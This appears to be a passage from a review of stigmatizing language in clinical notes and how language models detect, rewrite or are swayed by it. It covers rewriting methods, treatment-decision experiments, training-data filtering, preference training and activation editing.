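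In *Identifying and Reducing Stigmatizing Language in Home Health Care*, Zhang, Gupta and colleagues (2025) plan a more careful version of this tool for nurses who visit patients at home. They will compare three ways of rewording a sentence. The simplest replaces words using a list of synonyms that reviewers have checked. The second, called "delete, retrieve, and generate", typically removes the judgmental words, finds a similar sentence with neutral wording and builds a new sentence from the two. The third uses a language model to rewrite the whole sentence.

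Five reviewers, including nurses and a patient from a minority group, will rate each result from 1 to 5 on whether the stigmatizing language is gone and whether the meaning is intact. The team expects to finish in April 2027. Rating the two separately is a good decision, because a method can easily do well on one and badly on the other.

### One sentence, rewritten

A clinician might write in a note, "Noncompliant with evening insulin this week and refuses to check his blood sugar before driving." This sentence blames the patient, but it also records a missed treatment, a refusal and a danger to other people, because insulin can lower blood sugar enough to make a driver confused or unconscious.

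| Method | Result | Effect on the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "Uses evening insulin." | The missed insulin, the refusal and the driving risk all disappear |
| Synonym replacement | "Nonadherent to evening insulin this week and declines to check his blood sugar before driving." | Everything stays, including most of the blame |
| Factual restatement, from this line alone | "Did not take evening insulin as prescribed this week. Does not want to check his blood sugar before driving." | Everything stays, but the reasons are still missing |
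| Factual restatement, from a fuller record | "Missed evening insulin on three days this week, when late shifts ran past dinner. Does not check his blood sugar before driving because his meter is at home." | Everything stays, and the next clinician knows what to fix |

The version that deletes the information is the most polite, but it is the worst record because nobody who reads it would think to talk to the patient about driving. A model could easily write this version if its instructions banned "noncompliant" and "refuses" without asking it to keep the information in those words.

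Replacing individual words is much safer, but it achieves less. The replacement "nonadherent" still faults the patient, and the word list the Irvine team used for AI-drafted notes counts another replacement, "declined", as stigmatizing. A detector whose list omits "declined" would not flag it.

The last version is clearly the best, but a model can write it only if the record mentions the late shifts and the meter elsewhere. If it doesn't, the model should use the vaguer sentence in the third row. A model that adds a sympathetic explanation without evidence might write that the patient couldn't afford his insulin. That would be plausible but false, and could lead a social worker to address a problem the patient doesn't have.

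Some sentences cast doubt on a patient through the facts they report. The interview guide for the home-care project gives the example "claims smoking cessation, but ashtray still noted on nightstand". Changing "claims" to "reports" helps a little, though "but" and "still" also imply that the patient is lying. Leaving out the ashtray gives the patient the benefit of the doubt, but it hides a fire risk if the patient uses oxygen at home. "Reports having stopped smoking. Ashtray on nightstand." keeps both observations and lets the reader decide whether to ask. Some readers will still suspect the patient, and no wording that mentions the ashtray would prevent that.

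### How the wording of a note changes a model's decisions

Removing stigmatizing language from a summary doesn't help if that language in the original note has already influenced the model's recommendations. Huang and colleagues tested for this influence in nine models released between April 2025 and March 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and open-weight models from Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

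For each of four conditions, clinical experts wrote a neutral note about a fictional patient. They then replaced words, phrases or whole sentences to insert up to 21 pieces of stigmatizing language, seven each for doubt, blame and maligning. The vital signs and laboratory results stayed the same. Each model read a version of the note and chose one of four treatment options, which the team scored as follows.

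| Patient | 0 points | 50 points | 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sickle cell disease, severe pain | Ketorolac, a non-opioid painkiller | Morphine 4 mg, or hydromorphone 1 mg | Hydromorphone 4 mg |
| Obesity, knee pain | Continue the current plan | MRI scan, or referral to a surgeon | Both |
| Cirrhosis, swollen legs | Stress the importance of adherence | Also admit to the hospital to remove fluid, or refer for transplant evaluation | Both |
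| Fibromyalgia | Stress the importance of adherence | Also offer pregabalin (a drug for pain), or complete forms for workplace accommodations | Both |

Each note had 15 versions, from an entirely neutral one to one with all 21 insertions. The team combined each version with 128 sets of personal details, such as name, age, gender and race, so every model answered 1,920 queries per condition.

All nine models chose less intensive care when the notes contained stigmatizing language. A single stigmatizing sentence lowered the scores significantly, and more sentences lowered them further. Language that expressed doubt had the largest effect on treatment. Scores fell most for the patient with fibromyalgia and least for the patient with sickle cell disease. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because no test confirms fibromyalgia, so a model that gives less weight to the patient's account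 has little other evidence to use. Decisions changed most in Qwen and DeepSeek and least in GLM, a Chinese open-weight model.

The patient's stated race, gender and other details had far less influence than the wording. Developers have had years to train models not to respond to a patient's race, but perhaps much less reason to do the same for words such as "insists".

If the comparison pools all the models and conditions, it includes 4,608 decisions for each number of insertions, enough to make even a small average shift statistically significant. The single-sentence result doesn't mean that one sentence changes most decisions. Using 128 sets of personal details makes the estimates for these four notes more precise, but it doesn't show what would happen with other patients.

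A higher score doesn't always mean better care, since not every painful knee needs an MRI scan and a surgical referral. The experiment still works as long as the neutral and stigmatizing notes describe the same patient, because both notes should then lead to the same decision, whatever the right one is.

But the notes don't always describe quite the same patient. In the neutral cirrhosis note, the man "has remained abstinent from alcohol for the past 18 months", while in the other version he only claims this. Transplant programs often care a great deal about abstinence, so a careful doctor could reasonably want the claim confirmed. The neutral sickle cell note explains that the patient missed an appointment and a refill because he now has to wheel himself three blocks uphill from the bus stop. The stigmatizing version also mentions the three blocks, but doesn't connect them to the reports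 that he "no-showed" and has been "poorly compliant". The man with fibromyalgia wants pregabalin so that he can exercise in the neutral note, but refuses to exercise unless he gets it in the stigmatizing one. The neutral note also calls him "understandably frustrated", which is sympathetic rather than neutral.

Huang and colleagues go too far in attributing any difference in the decisions solely to the language, since some of the drop may come from lost explanations and some from a baseline that favors the patient. Even so, a clinician who leaves out the bus stop and writes "no-showed" makes it more likely that a patient in the same physical condition will get less treatment.

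The team also had the models complete a ten-question scale of clinicians' attitudes, with questions such as how much respect they have for the patient and whether the patient is likely to exaggerate discomfort. Scores fell for every model and every condition. On this scale, blame had the largest effect, and scores fell most for the patient with sickle cell disease. Huang and colleagues infer that stigmatizing language damages the model's underlying representation of the patient, but they measured only its answers. Some of the questions also come close to testing the model's recall of the note. One is about how likely the patient is to "fail to comply with medical advice", and a model that has just read "noncompliant" could answer "unlikely" only by ignoring the text.

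### Longer reasoning and self-rewriting

Huang and colleagues tried two remedies. For each condition, they tested them only on the model that stigmatizing language had affected most: DeepSeek for sickle cell disease, Qwen for obesity, Gemini for cirrhosis and Meta's Llama for fibromyalgia. The results may not hold for models that were less affected.

The model was also tested with its reasoning setting at high or maximum, so that it reasoned for longer before choosing. This reduced the effect of the stigmatizing language but didn't remove it. Treatment scores still fell as the number of stigmatizing sentences rose. The benefit of longer reasoning shrank when there were many of these sentences, and it almost vanished for the cirrhosis patient.

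The other remedy was self-rewriting, in which the model rewrote the note and then made its decision from the rewritten version. The team developed the prompt with clinical experts. It defines blame, doubt and maligning, and instructs the model to keep every clinically relevant fact and add nothing that the note doesn't state. Despite these precautions, self-rewriting did worse than longer reasoning. Neither remedy improved the attitude scores much.

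Huang and colleagues conclude that models are bad at recognizing stigmatizing language but still susceptible to it. This fits ChatGPT-4o's weak detection in the birth notes. Their conclusion isn't the only explanation, because they compared the decisions but didn't report how many of the 21 insertions each rewrite removed.

The researchers had each model rewrite its own notes because they considered a separate filtering model largely impractical in real hospitals. But Abridge, the ambient scribe in the six-hospital network, already runs a second model over every draft. A separate rewriter, perhaps one trained to detect stigmatizing language, is therefore realistic and worth testing.

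### Why a well-rated rewrite may not restore the decision

Raters gave ChatGPT's rewrites of the birth notes nearly full marks, but in the treatment experiment rewriting was the less effective of two partial remedies. The studies used different models and notes, so their results don't directly contradict each other, and there are good reasons a rewrite could succeed by one standard and fail by the other.

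The simplest explanation is that raters can score a reworded passage on its own, while a decision depends on everything left in the note. Suppose a model removes each stigmatizing phrase with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. It would remove all of them from 48% of notes with seven phrases and 11% of notes with 21 phrases. The other notes would keep at least one phrase, even if every individual rewrite deserved a 3 out of 3, and one sentence can be enough to shift a model's choices.

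A rewrite also can't restore facts that the clinician never wrote down. The stigmatizing sickle cell note describes the patient as "in our ED frequently" but omits the count of pain crises given in the neutral note. A model that follows the prompt and adds nothing can write that he often comes to the emergency department, but not how many crises he has had or why he comes. Even a perfect rewrite would fall short of the neutral note, so some of self-rewriting's apparent failure may be due to the missing facts. A fairer test would compare the model's rewrite with clinicians' rewrites of the same stigmatizing note under the same rules.

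A courteous sentence sometimes conveys the same judgment as the one it replaces. A rater would probably welcome a change from "claims to have remained abstinent" to "reports 18 months of abstinence", but the model may treat both as unconfirmed. "Refused exchange transfusions" and "has chosen not to receive exchange transfusions" also describe the same choice, which a clinician planning treatment needs to know about. A decision that stays the same after such a rewrite isn't necessarily biased.

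Human ratings of the rewrites are needed alongside treatment scores, because a rewrite can bring the scores back up by deleting unfavorable facts. In the stigmatizing sickle cell note, the patient "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early". If a rewrite left this out, a model might well choose the highest opioid dose, which scores 100 points. That dose may be right for a patient in severe pain who is used to opioids, but the model would have chosen it without the information that he often runs out of oxycodone early, and the rewrite would still be scored as a success.

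### How much detail rewriting loses

The ChatGPT study's averages and the treatment scores don't measure how many facts a rewrite drops from a long note. The best measurements come from Liu and colleagues' study of rephrased MIMIC notes. It found that small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, can lose more than two thirds of the facts in notes of over 2,000 words. Larger models would probably keep more. The models in the study were told to produce well-written text, not to remove stigma.

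The study also tested the effect of these losses by training classifiers on either original or rephrased notes and comparing their performance. The rephrased notes worked about as well as the originals for predicting death in the hospital or readmission within 30 days. The fairness of these predictions across age, gender and ethnic groups did not change significantly either. But F1 fell by 4% to 10% when the task was to assign the right billing codes out of about 8,000, which depends on small details.

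A rewritten note can thus pass a broad test of clinical usefulness and still have lost important details. For example, if the rewrite omits a missed evening dose of insulin, that could easily change what the next doctor prescribes, even though it would hardly change a prediction of death.

The models' most common mistake in rephrasing notes was misreading the clinical context. They also confused the order of events, mistook blood pressure readings for breathing rates, and invented names and dates where the original had blanks for privacy. Mental processes were among the types of concept they most often left out. That category is hard to interpret, but the omissions could include details such as a patient's reason for skipping a drug.

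Rewriting the notes in short chunks recovered most of the lost performance on billing codes. But short chunks can separate a stigmatizing label from its explanation. If "noncompliant" is in one chunk and the canceled bus route is in the next, the model can't connect them, so it has to keep the label, delete it or guess at a reason.

A hospital could check for these losses by listing the missed doses, refusals and safety risks in a sample of notes and looking for each one in the rewritten versions. It could also limit their effect by using the rewritten note only as input for the model and keeping the signed original in the record. Rewording only the flagged sentences would leave the rest of the text unchanged, but any stigmatizing language the detector missed would remain, and ChatGPT-4o missed about half of the language it was meant to detect.

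## Changing the training data or the model itself

Instructions and rewriting have to work on every new note. A developer could instead change the model once, before any hospital uses it, by cleaning the notes it learns from, correcting the example summaries it trains on, training it to prefer neutral wording or altering its internal calculations. But a summarizer probably repeats "noncompliant" mainly because the word is in the note it is summarizing, so a change made in advance prevents that only if it alters how the model summarizes.

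No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a clinical summarizer to avoid stigmatizing language. The evidence below comes from predictions, yes-or-no answers and invented case descriptions, and from generated summaries and notes that researchers judged for qualities other than stigmatizing language.

### Filtering the training notes

A developer can remove notes that contain stigmatizing language from the training data, delete only the stigmatizing words, or rewrite the passages. Any of these could reduce how often the model adds stigmatizing language that isn't in the source notes. For example, a model trained on few notes that call patients "difficult" would probably be less likely to use the word for a woman who was upset after waiting 11 hours for a scan.

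An experiment from a different field suggests that cleaning the training data may not prevent carry-over. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch after filtering out documents related to biological weapons. The models learned much less about the topic, but they could still use the information when it appeared in the prompt. A summarizer trained on clean notes could likewise copy "noncompliant with levetiracetam" from the note it is summarizing.

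Dropping whole notes would also waste a lot of clinical text. In *Echoes of Biases* (2023), Liu, Wang and colleagues searched MIMIC-III for 33 stigmatizing words and phrases and found at least one in 21.5% of all notes, 24.2% of notes about Black patients and 19.3% of notes about Asian patients. The loss could be far greater for some conditions. At the rate Weiner and colleagues reported, a developer would discard more than half of the history-and-physical notes about patients with substance-related diagnoses, and the model would learn less about treating them.

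Rewriting the training notes keeps more of the text but has the same weaknesses as rewriting notes at the time of use. Huang and colleagues' prompt for this rewriting counts "unnecessary social, economic, or demographic details" as a form of maligning. The prompt limits this to details with no clinical relevance, but a model has to decide which those are. It could easily delete the canceled bus route that explains the missed doses in the epilepsy note.

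### The "Echoes of Biases" experiment

Liu and colleagues' study is an early test of removing stigmatizing language from training data. Their model used intensive care notes to predict whether the patient would die in the hospital. It did not generate text, so the results can't show what a summarizer would write. The team trained the model from scratch because many existing clinical models had already been trained on MIMIC.

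They deleted the listed words and left the rest of each note in place. In one version they deleted the words from every note, and in another only from notes by "central" clinicians, the 1,022 of 1,492 who shared more patients with colleagues than average.

| Measure | Original notes | All listed words deleted | Only central clinicians' words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all data | 81.6% | 86.4% | 88.1% |
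| F1, all data | 64.7% | 66.4% | 66.8% |
| Recall for patients who died, all data | 46.3% | about 34% | about 30% |
| F1, White patients, first 24 hours | 64.1% | 63.8% | 64.0% |
| F1, Black patients, first 24 hours | 61.1% | 63.7% | 68.7% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that deleting the words makes the model both more accurate and fairer. The third row casts doubt on the first claim. The paper gives that recall only for the original notes, but the other two values follow from its published scores. If $A$ is accuracy, $R$ is the average recall for the two outcomes and $\pi$ is the share of notes about patients who died (13.4%), then

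$$\text{recall for patients who died} = \frac{2(1-\pi)R - A}{1 - 2\pi}.$$

Accuracy rose largely because the model predicted death less often. A model that always predicted survival would be right about 86.6% of the time, slightly more often than the model trained without any of the listed words. The team warns that lower recall is dangerous in medicine because the model misses more high-risk patients.

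Some of the deleted words probably carried clinical information. In Liu and colleagues' main example, a patient fell down some steps, lost consciousness and was "very combative" on waking. Combativeness after a blow to the head can be a sign of brain injury, which a doctor would want to know about. Liu and colleagues treat the word as noise because hiding it from the trained model raised the predicted risk of death from 48.2% to 59.8%, a better prediction given that the patient died. The deleted words also include "compliance", which in intensive care often describes how easily the lungs stretch, and "narcotics", which may simply be the patient's painkillers.

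The fairness results are also hard to interpret. With notes from the first 24 hours, deleting all the listed words nearly closed a 3-point gap in F1 between White and Black patients. Deleting only the central clinicians' words produced a 4.7-point gap in favor of Black patients. The paper claims that this second method is fairer. The better predictions for Black patients are welcome, but the claim isn't obviously right, because the new gap is larger than the original one.

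The result may not be reliable either. Only about 7% of the notes are about Black patients, and few of those patients died. Based on the published scores, patients who died account for about 5.5% of the 24-hour test notes about Black patients in the first two versions and 4.7% in the third. The third version may therefore have used different test notes, which would make its score hard to compare with the others.

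Another of the team's tests suggests that deleting stigmatizing words would leave some racial bias in place. The team added a sentence to every test note and measured recall for patients who died. "Pt is a Caucasian" hardly changed recall (46.0%), while "Pt is an African American" lowered it to 40.6%. Adding a history of "drug abuse" lowered recall by a further 4.6 points for White patients and 4.1 for Black patients. Because this drop was similar for both groups, the gap between them came from the statement of race, which would remain after stigmatizing words were deleted.

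### Correcting the example summaries

Fine-tuning on corrected summaries is more promising for stigmatizing language that carries over from the notes, because it teaches the model how to summarize. A developer could pair the original epilepsy note with a summary that says the patient went nine days without levetiracetam because she couldn't get to the pharmacy. Training on such pairs would teach the model to replace the label with the facts.

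Training a model on notes paired with neutral summaries works only if the notes keep words like "noncompliant". If the developer removes such a word from both the note and the summary, the training data has no example of how to handle it, and the model may copy the word when a real note contains it.

The nearest test concerned unsupported statements, not stigmatizing language. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) took 100 summaries that doctors had written for patients in MIMIC-IV. Two medical students compared each summary with the doctor's account of the hospital stay and marked 286 errors, mostly statements that the account didn't support. The team removed or replaced the errors, then fine-tuned Llama 2 separately on the original and the corrected summaries.

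On 20 test cases, the corrected examples reduced errors from 2.60 to 1.55 per summary. The number of missing key facts hardly changed (3.77 and 3.73), so the model didn't become more faithful just by leaving things out. However, it used more medical jargon.

The method could plausibly also reduce stigmatizing language that the model adds itself. After training on the original summaries, Llama called a patient's pneumonia "mild" without support from the source, and calling a patient "difficult" without support would be the same kind of error. But when the model copies "noncompliant" from the source, the summary matches the source, so reviewers would need to check separately for judgmental wording to reduce this kind of copying.

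That would take time, since each student spent about 36 hours labeling the 100 doctor-written summaries and settling disagreements. A research team or a large hospital could manage that, but a strong general model may do just as well with no clinicians' summaries to imitate as with corrected ones. GPT-4 made 0.70 errors per summary when its prompt included five original examples, 0.40 with five corrected ones and 0.45 with no examples. With only 20 test cases, the last two figures are practically the same.

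### Training on preferences

Another approach is to show the model two summaries of the same note and train it to favor the better one. In a common version, direct preference optimization, training pushes down

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p(y_w \mid x)}{p_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p(y_l \mid x)}{p_0(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

Here $x$ is the note, $y_w$ is the preferred summary and $y_l$ is the rejected one. The model being trained gives the probabilities $p$, and a frozen copy of the starting model gives $p_0$. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model can move from the frozen copy. The loss falls as the preferred summary becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

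Training on pairs of preferred and rejected summaries could reduce both the stigmatizing language a model carries over from notes and the language it introduces, but the result depends on the pairs. If all the rejected summaries contain labels and the preferred ones are merely polite, the model could learn to leave out missed doses. For the epilepsy note, the preferred summary could be "Seizure after nine days without levetiracetam, because she could not get to the pharmacy", paired with several rejected summaries that make different mistakes.

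| Rejected summary | What the pair teaches |
|---|---|
| "Seizure in a patient noncompliant with levetiracetam" | Replace the label with what happened |
| "Seizure with a low levetiracetam level" | Keep the missed doses |
| "Seizure after she could not afford levetiracetam" | Don't invent a reason |

Fan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Language Models with Clinical Expertise*, trained a small model, Mistral-7B, this way to rewrite intensive care nursing notes in a clearer and more professional style. They built 21,210 pairs from MIMIC-III notes, with expert-checked texts written by GPT as the preferred versions. Experts' average ratings rose from 65.2 to 79.6 out of 100 for accuracy and from 62.8 to 77.3 for completeness. The experts rated five qualities in total, but did not rate judgmental wording.

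The training changed how the model wrote, but it didn't make the facts reliable. In the paper's main example, the source note records that staff reduced a patient's oxygen setting to 50%. The trained model wrote that it fell "from 60% to 50%", inventing the 60%, and also invented starting values for two other ventilator settings. The untrained model made other mistakes with the same note but didn't invent any starting values. A summarizer trained to sound respectful could also invent details, such as a reason for missed doses, which would be harder to spot than a false ventilator setting.

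Training could also reward stigmatizing language. *RASPER* (2026) describes a clinical summarizer whose reward rises when its summaries help another model predict what happens to the patient. If "noncompliant" improved the predictions, the reward would favor keeping it, whether or not the summary also gave a reason, such as the bus route. The system also gives the same reward to all of a patient's visit summaries, so a summary with a stigmatizing label could be rewarded for useful facts in another.

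A developer could subtract a penalty for stigmatizing language from the model's reward during training. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* includes a yes-or-no question about whether a summary contains such language. The answer could determine the penalty, although the question was designed for evaluation, not training. If a detector answered it automatically, the model might learn to use stigmatizing phrases that the detector misses, such as "failed to take her medication as directed", so people would still need to read some of the summaries.

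### Changing the model's activations

Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes a particular text. Changing them can alter the output without retraining the model, but the developer first has to find the right ones. Researchers have found and changed activations related to patients' gender and race, but apparently not those related to blame or doubt.

In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They gave the open model OLMo-7B the sentence "The patient is Male" and saved its activations at the word "Male". They then asked the model to invent a patient with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, and inserted the saved activations where the model processed the disease's name.

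Without the patch, 98% of the invented patients were women. Patching one middle layer made all of them men when the team at least doubled the strength of the inserted activations. The text remained about as fluent as before. Race was harder to change because the model represented it in both early and middle layers. Patching a single layer affected race less than gender, and patching up to 11 neighboring layers at once worked better.

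The team then used patching to look for bias in a more realistic task. They took 1,000 accounts of hospital stays by women with anxiety, leaving out any that mentioned depression, and asked the model whether each patient was at risk of depression. For the gender test, they first replaced words such as "she" and "female" with neutral ones. The model answered yes 3.5 percentage points more often when patched to treat the patient as female rather than male, and 8.25 points more often when patched to treat the patient as Black rather than White. The race gap varied a lot with the wording of the question.

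When also prompted to state the patient's gender or race, the model gave the patched gender about 95% of the time and the patched race about 78% of the time. It never stated the opposite gender or the other race in the comparison. Patching therefore worked for both but was less dependable for race. The experiment revealed bias but involved no attempt to remove it.

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, tried to find and reduce racial bias in two small Gemma 2 models using sparse autoencoders. These tools break a model's activations into many features, each of which ideally represents one concept. The feature that best predicted that a patient was Black responded to "African American", but also to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

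Turning this feature up increased how often the models predicted that a patient would become "belligerent", by 51 percentage points in one model and 80 in the other. The team chose the strength of the change partly by how often it produced a "yes", so these figures are probably inflated. But the same experiment with features for White patients changed the rate by only −1 and 9 points. Race never appeared in the models' explanations, so a clinician reading them would have had no warning that it had affected the prediction.

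In a simple task, where the smaller model made up patients with cocaine abuse, switching the feature off lowered the share who were Black from 88% to 46%. A prompt to avoid stereotypes lowered it to 64%. With real hospital notes and more detailed medical cases, however, switching off seven to nine race-related features barely changed the answers. A plain instruction not to make assumptions based on race reduced the racial gap in four of five tests, though it overcorrected in the one on cocaine abuse.

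Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in realistic tasks the models' representation of race may be spread out and mixed with medical concepts. Only 4.3% of the discharge summaries they used to find the features mentioned race. Removing every indirect clue to race could mean removing information about cocaine use or pregnancy complications that a doctor needs. Adversarial debiasing, which trains a model to hide the patient's group, has the same problem.

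Even a perfect edit of this kind wouldn't stop the model from copying "noncompliant" from a note, whatever the patient's race. A developer could look for a feature that represents blame and turn it down while the model writes, which might reduce copying directly. But if the same feature also helps the model represent missed treatment, the summary could omit the missed doses as well as the label.
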